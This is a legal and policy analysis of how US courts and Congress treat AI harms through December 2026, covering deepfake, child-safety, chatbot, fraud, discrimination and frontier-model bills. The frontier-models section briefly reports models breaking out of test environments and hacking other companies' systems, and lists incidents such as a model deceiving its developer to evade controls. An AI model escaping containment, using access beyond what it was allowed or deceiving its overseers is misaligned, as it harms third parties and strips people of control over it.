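No challenge to the Take It Down Act appears to have reached a court by early December 2026, and nobody can sue over the other measures until they become law. Rulings on similar laws, most of them passed by states, are the best guide to how these measures would fare. Those rulings suggest that Congress has a fairly good chance of defending laws that punish people for publishing nonconsensual sexual images, but less chance of defending limits on what teenagers can read or discuss.

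### How courts test a speech law

The First Amendment limits both Congress and the states. It leaves a few categories of expression unprotected, including fraud, defamation, obscenity, and CSAM made with real children. Material is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

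Outside these categories, judges ask whether a law is "content based", meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. If so, they normally use strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do so, and it usually loses. A ban on showing teenagers posts about dieting would face this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. This test would probably apply to a ban on sending teenagers notifications after midnight, whatever the subject.

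Challengers can attack a law as it applies to them or try to strike it down entirely. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, made the second route harder. The Supreme Court held that a platform's choices about which views to carry can be expression. But as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains, the Court also required lower courts to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against all its legitimate ones. A law with many valid applications can therefore survive even if some are not.

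### AI images of children who do not exist

The Supreme Court lets governments ban sexual images of real children, even when they are kept at home, because producing them involves abuse and circulating them prolongs the harm. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that merely appeared to show a minor, and an adult-entertainment trade association sued. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down that extension. It reasoned that no child is abused when an image is made without one, and that the ban covered much material that was not obscene.

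The Court did not rule on a separate ban on "morphed" pictures, which are made by altering innocent photographs of real children, but it remarked that they "implicate the interests of real children". A forged nude of a classmate is much more like a morphed picture than a picture of an invented child, so the 2002 decision threatens deepfake laws less than it might seem to.

Congress responded in 2003 with a ban on obscene depictions of minors, whether or not the minors exist. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg. They accuse him of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic images of young children and of sending some to a minor. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government could not prosecute him for possessing the images at home. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, relied on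 *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material.

The government had argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images, and make real victims harder to identify. The opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), concludes that the Supreme Court rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that a lower court must follow that decision. Lee and one colleague added that they would welcome new guidance from the justices. Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) also calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law. There is no public sign that the government has asked it to. The usual 90-day deadline for asking passed on 23 November, although a justice can extend it.

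The ruling is narrow, and Anderegg still faces charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. The two rulings are compatible because the right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to obtain it from others.

The identification argument is also much stronger than it was in 2002, when convincing fakes were rare. Prosecutors could try the newer argument that images of real victims may have contributed to what some models can produce. In 2023 Stanford researchers found abuse images in a large dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Whether that connection to real abuse is close enough is untested.

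### Age checks and limits on social media

Texas requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and the Court considered the burden on adults incidental. Two decades earlier, the Court had sided with challengers to a federal law on similar material, partly because filtering software seemed less restrictive than age checks.

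*Paxton* does not settle whether governments can require age checks for services whose content is mostly lawful for children. NetChoice, the technology industry group, has brought many of the cases on that question, and trial judges have mostly ruled in its favor. They have often applied strict scrutiny because of how a state defined the platforms its law covered. A Virginia law, for example, limited children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit. It exempted sites consisting mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping, and the judge held that these exemptions favored some subjects over others.

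Appeals courts have been more sympathetic to the states. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law that bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with addictive features and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The court treated the law as content neutral because it defined platforms by their features, and noted that it did not restrict older teenagers. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to Ohio's parental-consent law in 2026, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the law passed strict scrutiny, and the other thought NetChoice had not produced enough evidence to strike down the whole law.

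These wins are less secure than they look. The Florida ruling was preliminary. When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law in August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

California's children's code regulates how companies design services, not just who can use them. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on its requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court thought this effectively made companies censors for the state. But in 2025 the same court mostly rejected a challenge to a separate California law on personalized feeds. The rulings suggest that states have more freedom to regulate how a feed works than to decide which lawful posts are harmful.

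### Election deepfakes

*Kohls v. Bonta* shows how a deepfake law can fail when it covers political speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which let people sue over materially deceptive election content. It required parodies to carry a label at least as large as any other text on the screen. Kohls argued that the label would have filled his screen and ruined the joke.

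Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down on First Amendment grounds in August 2025. He thought less restrictive responses were available, including answering false speech with more speech. The companion law on platforms, AB 2655, failed because of Section 230, so only the AB 2839 ruling is direct evidence about free-speech challenges. That ruling came from a trial judge and does not bind other courts.

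Minnesota's election deepfake law is still in force. It covers deepfakes shared without the depicted person's consent within 90 days before an election, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law, but in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court refused because Franson waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. The decision therefore gives little indication of whether the law is constitutional.

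### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has gone further than Congress by regulating the tools that make sexual deepfakes. Its law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Legislators passed it 197 to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

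Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban is content based and far too broad, covering even harmless pictures of shirtless men. According to TechSpot, xAI calculates that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the federal Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August. The department prosecutes people for publishing forged nudes, but in this case it supported a challenge to a ban on the tools that make them.

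Judge Donovan Frank refused three times to block Minnesota's law, most recently when xAI asked him to suspend it during an appeal, as Miller reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026). Frank held that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and he left the harder constitutional questions for later. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). No later ruling has been reported.

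Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order gave no reasons. Judges deciding whether to pause a law normally consider the challenger's chance of winning, so the order is a mildly good sign for xAI. It is not a ruling that the law violates the First Amendment.

Minnesota has a strong reason to target the tools, since a ban can prevent a forgery while a removal request comes only after publication. But a tool's maker cannot easily know whether an adult has agreed to a picture or what a user plans to do with it. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by targeting products designed or marketed mainly for making nonconsensual images.

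### How the federal measures compare

| Measure | Outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act's crime | Fairly secure | Narrow definition, with consent and harm requirements for adults |
| Take It Down Act's removal duty | Exposed in part | Covers some lawful images |
| DEFIANCE Act | Fairly secure | Targets individuals who knew of, or recklessly ignored, the lack of consent |
| NO FAKES Act | Mixed | Covers political and artistic imitations as well as commercial ones |
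| Age checks for sexual sites | Secure | Closely resembles the Texas law |
| KOSA's duty of care | Exposed | Some listed harms depend on what posts say |
| Chatbot disclosures | Fairly secure | Require a short factual statement |
| Ban on AI companions for minors | Most exposed | Bars all minors from lawful conversations, even with parents' permission |

### The Take It Down Act's crime

The crime depends on what an image shows, so judges would probably use strict scrutiny. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court applied that test to a similar state law, a ban on sharing private sexual images, and upheld it in a decision that Masnick quotes. The court refused to declare such images a new category of unprotected speech. It upheld the ban because the law defined the images precisely, required intentional sharing without consent, and exempted journalism, education and other legitimate uses. The highest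 courts of Illinois, Indiana and Vermont have also upheld similar laws.

The federal crime has most of the same limits for images of adults. Forgeries complicate the comparison, because a fake nude does not reveal a true private fact. But a realistic forgery gives viewers a false impression of a real person, much as defamation does, and can cause the same humiliation as a leaked photograph. A ban on clearly labelled forgeries is harder to defend on that basis, because they deceive fewer people.

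The rules on minors are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than one might expect of child-safety laws. Miers argues that they drop limits that have kept CSAM laws constitutional, since they cover simple nudity as well as sexual conduct. They do require an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass, degrade or arouse, which should exclude family photographs and medical images. Most prosecutions would probably survive a challenge because of that requirement, though no court has decided whether it can adequately replace the older limits.

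The first ruling may come from a criminal case. James Strahler pleaded guilty, but the two defendants in Brooklyn are charged only under the Act, so they have a strong reason to challenge it.

### The removal duty

Supporters can argue that the duty covers a narrow kind of image, and that a platform hosting a stranger's stolen nude is not usually trying to express a view. The duty begins only after a signed request, requires only reasonable compliance, and leaves the FTC to prove its case before a judge. Congress has also required something similar for copyright since 1998 without losing a First Amendment challenge.

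The comparison with copyright also helps the Act's critics. A platform that rejects a copyright notice loses a special protection from liability, but it can still win in court by showing that the material was lawful. Under the Take It Down Act, ignoring a valid request is itself the violation, even if publishing the picture was lawful. In the earlier example of a topless protest, the photographer would have committed no crime, but a platform could face a penalty for keeping the picture up. Critics can fairly say that Congress has ordered platforms to remove lawful news photographs before any judge has considered them. Greeno (2025), who supports the Act's aims, finds its language ambiguous and its exceptions too few.

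The critics have the better argument about news photographs, but this would not necessarily invalidate the whole duty. Most valid requests probably concern images that Congress can restrict, and *Moody* requires judges to consider those too. A court could forbid penalties over newsworthy images and leave the rest in force. It could also interpret the duty narrowly, as a federal appeals court did in 2023 when it upheld FOSTA by limiting it to people who aid or abet prostitution.

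Finding a plaintiff may be difficult. Meta and Google endorsed the Act, and large platforms gain little from defending the right to host disputed nudes. A user whose picture is taken down might sue, but would have to show that the law, not the platform's own policy, caused the removal.

### The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES Acts

A private lawsuit must also satisfy the First Amendment, because a court enforces the judgment. The DEFIANCE Act's core seems about as secure as the Take It Down Act's criminal ban, since it concerns sexual forgeries of identifiable people who did not consent. The DEFIANCE Act is most vulnerable in two places. It covers forgeries even when they are clearly labeled as fake, which weakens the analogy with defamation. It also lets someone sue over a forgery that its maker never meant to share. The maker could cite *Stanley* and argue that the government has no business policing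 what he looks at alone. The plaintiff could reply that *Stanley* did not involve a victim whose face the defendant had used. That is a good reply, but a court might still ask how a secret image harmed her.

The NO FAKES Act rests on an older legal basis, the right of publicity. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a "human cannonball" sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, because the broadcast threatened his ability to earn a living. A cloned voice on a commercial song raises a similar concern, but a fake speech by a senator does not, and *Kohls v. Bonta* suggests that judges will be suspicious of rules that burden political satire. The bill's exemptions for parody and news make it more defensible than California's law. Its removal system is the greater risk, because platforms can owe large damages if they misjudge an exemption. A court could uphold the property right while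 limiting that system.

### KOSA's duty of care

KOSA's rules on features such as autoplay would probably face only intermediate scrutiny. Its duty of care is more vulnerable to challenge where it covers eating disorders and suicidal behavior, because complying would often mean showing teenagers fewer posts on those subjects. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked a state requirement to keep minors away from material promoting similar harms. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's children's code also suggests that this part of KOSA is vulnerable.

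KOSA's sponsors have tried to avoid this problem with a provision in their 2025 text that would forbid officials from enforcing the duty because of users' viewpoints. That helps, but a law can be content based even if it treats every view on a subject equally. The text also covers services that minors are "reasonably likely" to use. Two of the three judges in the Ohio case thought a similar definition required strict scrutiny because it depended partly on a site's subject matter.

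The outcome could change depending on whether a feed is expression if its algorithm responds only to users' behavior, which the Supreme Court expressly did not decide in *Moody*. If such a feed is not expression, platforms would have a weaker free-speech claim of their own, although teenagers would still have a right to receive lawful speech. The House's shorter list of harms is easier to defend because it mostly concerns illegal conduct, such as drug sales and sexual exploitation. House leaders therefore have a real legal reason to leave out the mental health harms.

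### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

No appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

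Some doubt that a model's output is speech because the First Amendment protects people who express ideas, and a model may write a sentence nobody at the company chose or foresaw. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody* about platforms that hand content moderation to AI. On the other side, companies make deliberate choices about how their models answer, and the Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 partly because they convey ideas through dialogue and a player's interaction with a virtual world.

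The best argument for protecting chatbot output is probably that users have a right to receive information. If a state forbade chatbots to discuss abortion, it would restrict what people could learn, whether or not the software had anything to express. Companies could still be held liable for fraud even if chatbot output were protected. But if the output were not speech and users had no right to receive it, most of the chatbot bills would face little First Amendment difficulty.

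### Age checks and companion bans

The KIDS Act's age checks for sexual sites use the same one-third threshold as the Texas law and are the most likely of the age-check proposals to survive a challenge. The requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is not human also looks safe, because courts are more tolerant of short, factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures than of bans.

The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors would be much harder to defend. Most conversations with a companion are not obscene, so *Paxton* does not directly support the ban. A court might also consider the ban content based, because its coverage can depend on whether a chatbot responds to "emotional disclosures". In 2011, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It was not persuaded by studies that showed only a correlation between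 the games and aggression. The evidence on companions is similarly limited.

Supporters of the GUARD Act's ban could argue that it targets an addictive product, as Florida's law does. But Florida's law exempts 16- and 17-year-olds and lets parents decide for 14- and 15-year-olds, while the GUARD Act covers everyone under 18 and gives parents no choice. Because of those differences, a court could strike down the ban even under intermediate scrutiny. The CHATBOT Act's parental-consent rule is easier to defend and has some support from the Ohio decision, though it also burdens teenagers who want to discuss something privately.

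Bans on particular kinds of dangerous output are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than bans on companionship. The GUARD Act's crime concerning sexual conduct with minors would often cover obscene material. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. The CHATBOT Act's rule against "materially assisting suicide" resembles the ban that was upheld, while the GUARD Act's crime of soliciting a minor's suicide falls between encouraging and assisting.

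## How has Congress treated other AI harms?

Congress has passed no law on most of the harms that people attribute to AI. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm last updated on 3 August, lists dozens of bills and one enacted law, the Take It Down Act. The list is selective. For example, the annual defense act of December 2025 also has provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those provisions, however, concern the government's own use of AI. The table shows the furthest stage that a federal measure on each of nine harms had reached by early December 2026.

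| Harm | Leading measure | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act | Law since 19 May 2025 |
| Children's online safety | KIDS Act | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |
| Chatbots and minors | KIDS Act, chatbot title | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |
| Likeness rights | NO FAKES Act | Approved by Senate Judiciary Committee, 18 June 2026 |
| Election deepfakes | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Introduced |
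| AI fraud and voice cloning | AI Fraud Accountability Act | Introduced |
| Discrimination by automated decisions | Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Introduced |
| Job loss | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Introduced |

Steptoe's tracker does not record committee votes. Six weeks after a Senate committee approved the NO FAKES Act, the tracker still listed it as introduced, so bills in the bottom five rows could also have cleared a committee. None of the bills in those rows appears to have had a floor vote since August.

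### Election deepfakes

Senator Amy Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people from distributing materially deceptive AI-made audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. An earlier version got further than the current one, passing the Senate Rules Committee by 9 votes to 2 in May 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. The November 2026 midterms took place without any such federal law.

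Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, would require a clear label on covered political communications that contain substantially AI-generated images, sound or video, and would have the Federal Election Commission write the details. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, would ban false AI-made election media but let news organizations show it in genuine coverage. A labelling rule should be easier to defend in court than a ban, although the California law that a judge struck down in 2025 failed partly because of the label it required on parodies. Labels also do little about the worst cases, since someone who fakes a candidate's voice to deceive voters is unlikely to label the recording.

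Existing law covers some of this conduct indirectly. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged robocalls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. A state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The caller ID rules would not have applied if he had posted the same recording online.

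### Fraud and cloned voices

Republicans and Democrats have cosponsored several bills on AI fraud, but none has reached the floor. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, from Republicans Vern Buchanan of Florida and Tim Sheehy of Montana, would make it illegal to digitally impersonate a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, from California Democrat Ted Lieu and Florida Republican Neal Dunn, would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. The QUIET Act would require robocallers to disclose that they are using AI and raise the penalties for some kinds of impersonation by voice or text.

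None of these would fill a gap as large as the one that existed for forged nudes. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice and persuades his grandmother to wire $5,000 for bail is already committing wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The Federal Communications Commission also ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so robocallers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. But the grandmother still lacks a way to find the caller and recover the money. Buchanan and Sheehy's bill would help somewhat with finding the caller by providing for cooperation with foreign police, which may be more useful than the new offense.

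The SCAM Act, which also has a sponsor from each party, targets online platforms, which are easier to find than scammers. It would bar them from running paid fraudulent commercial advertisements without taking reasonable steps to prevent them. Platforms would have to verify who their advertisers are and let users report suspected scams. The bill covers fraudulent advertising whether or not the advertiser used AI, so it would apply to a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, but not to a scam phone call.

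### Discrimination by software

Yvette Clarke, who cast the only committee vote against the Take It Down Act, leads the House version of the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, and Ed Markey leads the Senate version. The bill would protect people from bias and discrimination by algorithms and let them sue companies that violate their rights. Markey's No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying predominantly on an automated system for a decision about a worker or applicant. Employers would have to disclose that they used one and let applicants opt out. Developers would have to test these systems before release and assess their effects afterwards.

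Suppose a 52-year-old woman applies for 80 jobs through the same recruitment software and receives 80 rejections within hours. Federal law already forbids employers to discriminate by age, race or sex, whatever tool they use. But she may not know that software rejected her, and she can't see how it treated younger applicants. Markey's bill would require employers to tell her that they used an automated system, and she could ask them not to process her application that way. Some applicants are already trying to use the existing law. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed age-discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed as a collective action, in which many people can join one suit.

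The parties disagree about algorithmic discrimination much more than about fraud. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, which require proof that a practice hurts one group more than another but not that anyone intended it. Most claims about biased algorithms are of this kind, because a program has no intent to prove. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he singled out a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. Democrats are the lead sponsors of the Civil Rights Act and the No Robot Bosses Act, and of narrower bills on insurers who let software refuse treatment and on sellers who use personal data to set each customer's price.

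### Job loss

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would track job losses but not try to prevent them. Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsor it in the Senate. Major companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile a public report. This would be useful because nobody now has a reliable count, but the count's accuracy would depend heavily on which layoffs employers attributed to AI. A company that replaced 200 support staff with a chatbot during a weak year could attribute those layoffs to poor business instead.

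Other bills would pay to help workers adjust to AI. One would fund training in the industries AI affects most, and another would give employers a tax credit of 30 percent of the cost of teaching staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Two workplace bills passed the House on 20 January 2026. They would promote the use of AI by having small business development centers and the Small Business Administration teach owners about it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would instead halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws to ensure, among other things, that workers share the gains.

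### Frontier models

Congress paid little attention to catastrophic risk until 2026. Lawmakers worry that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, could help somebody build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a marked change in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Models then broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, gave these incidents as a reason for legislation.

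By early December there were three serious bills on the subject, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who would run the evaluations and whether a company would need permission before releasing a model.

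The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July. It would have required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for an independent audit every year and report serious incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes among these incidents the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The largest developers would also have had to hire a government-licensed private organization to assess them at least every six months. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended its development, release or internal use, at first for 45 days and then for 90. Violating the order could have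 cost up to $10 million a day.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version has no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. It would set up a licensing system under which companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. A later president, however, could not simply drop a statute.

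The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

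Suppose a company plans to use a finished model for its own research for several months before selling it. The MONITOR Act's release rule would require the company to get approval when it was ready to sell. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop the internal use too, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test the model before the research began. The timing matters if the danger comes from what a model does inside the company, such as breaking out of its network or helping to build a more capable successor.

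The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. The Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. By then, companies would have released several new generations of models. The act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican has formally backed it.

Two other proposals are at opposite ends of the debate. In September Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make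 it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Children in the fight over state laws

Since early 2025 the most contested question about AI in Congress has been whether to stop the states from regulating it, and concern for children's safety has repeatedly determined the outcome. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Republicans put it in Trump's tax and spending bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority. Everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money.

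Marsha Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act on voices and likenesses, objected. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, CSAM and people's likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. State laws about companion chatbots burden AI more than other software, so a company could have argued that the exemption left out the laws parents cared about most. Child-safety advocates attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it a day after it became public.

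On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz had spent weeks trying to save the measure and voted to remove it only after the compromise collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail and that opponents described as a threat to children. Republican leaders kept looking for another bill to attach preemption to, and that autumn they considered the defense bill, but they did not succeed.

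Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would override many of those laws, but not otherwise lawful ones on child safety. The order did not exempt child-safety laws from the task force's lawsuits. The department has since backed xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, which protects children as well as adults.

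In 2026 child-safety bills became part of a proposed trade for limits on state AI laws. Blackburn released a draft in March that would have overridden at least some of those laws while preserving some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By June she was leading work on the text of the White House's offer, which Stan describes as a three-year block on state AI regulation in exchange for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. The offer met the condition she had set in 2025, when she said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as KOSA.

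Whether the trade would have helped children depends on the exemptions in the final text. KOSA mainly concerns social media, whereas California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. Unless those laws were exempt, a family in California could have gained a federal duty of care covering their daughter's video feed but lost, for three years, the state's rules on how a chatbot must respond if she mentions suicide. Congress had not passed such a package by early December.

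Obernolte and Trahan published a different plan that month, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use or deploy them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said the draft would override part of California's law on watermarks and its rule that developers summarize their training data.

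Opponents again invoked children. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that states had already done far more than the draft would on "child safety and consumer protections". On a plain reading, most of those laws would have survived, since a rule on what a chatbot says to a teenager concerns the model's use, not its development. Others, such as Minnesota's nudification ban, would have been harder to classify. The ban applies to software developers among others, and one way to comply is to train a model so that it can't produce the images. A developer could have argued that the ban regulates development, and the state would have had to persuade a judge otherwise. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its preemption was so broad that the draft was harmful overall.

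The sponsors then scaled back their attempt to override state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states only from adding new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, leaving child-safety laws unaffected. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, praised it for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

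Senate leaders had not followed by September. Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were then drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies would be able to challenge a decision to block their models in federal court. Stan (2026) relays these terms from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators still disagreed over who would run the safety tests and how much power to give the government. Cruz had earlier cancelled a committee meeting on AI legislation, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety before the August recess. The committee instead approved KOSA and two chatbot bills that month.

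Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The leaders' draft is not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December. On 16 September a coalition told Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and organizations focused on catastrophic risk. They asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, and said that further chatbot protections for children also deserved Congress's attention.

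### Regulation without a new statute

While these bills were pending, the FTC used its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

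The FTC had announced no case against either company by early December, and a subpoena does not itself accuse a company of wrongdoing. A deception case would be fairly straightforward if a company had told customers that it tested every model for a particular danger but had skipped the test. An unfairness case over a model that hacked another business would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that consumers were hurt. The agency cannot use these powers to require a company to get approval before releasing a model.

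The administration has also put pressure on developers directly. In early June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December, a White House group called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reports for frontier developers, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

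### The new majority

Democrats won both chambers in November and will choose the committee chairs from January. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell is in line to replace him. She set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other AI harms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The change should help bills on discrimination, which have depended on Democratic sponsors, get at least hearings and committee votes. It also makes a broad override of state laws less likely, though Democrats including Trahan and Klobuchar have worked on drafts that contained one.

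Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. When this Congress ends, its unfinished bills will lapse. This will set back the SAFE AI Act the least, because its sponsors had not yet introduced it.

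## What makes an AI harm easy or hard for Congress to address?

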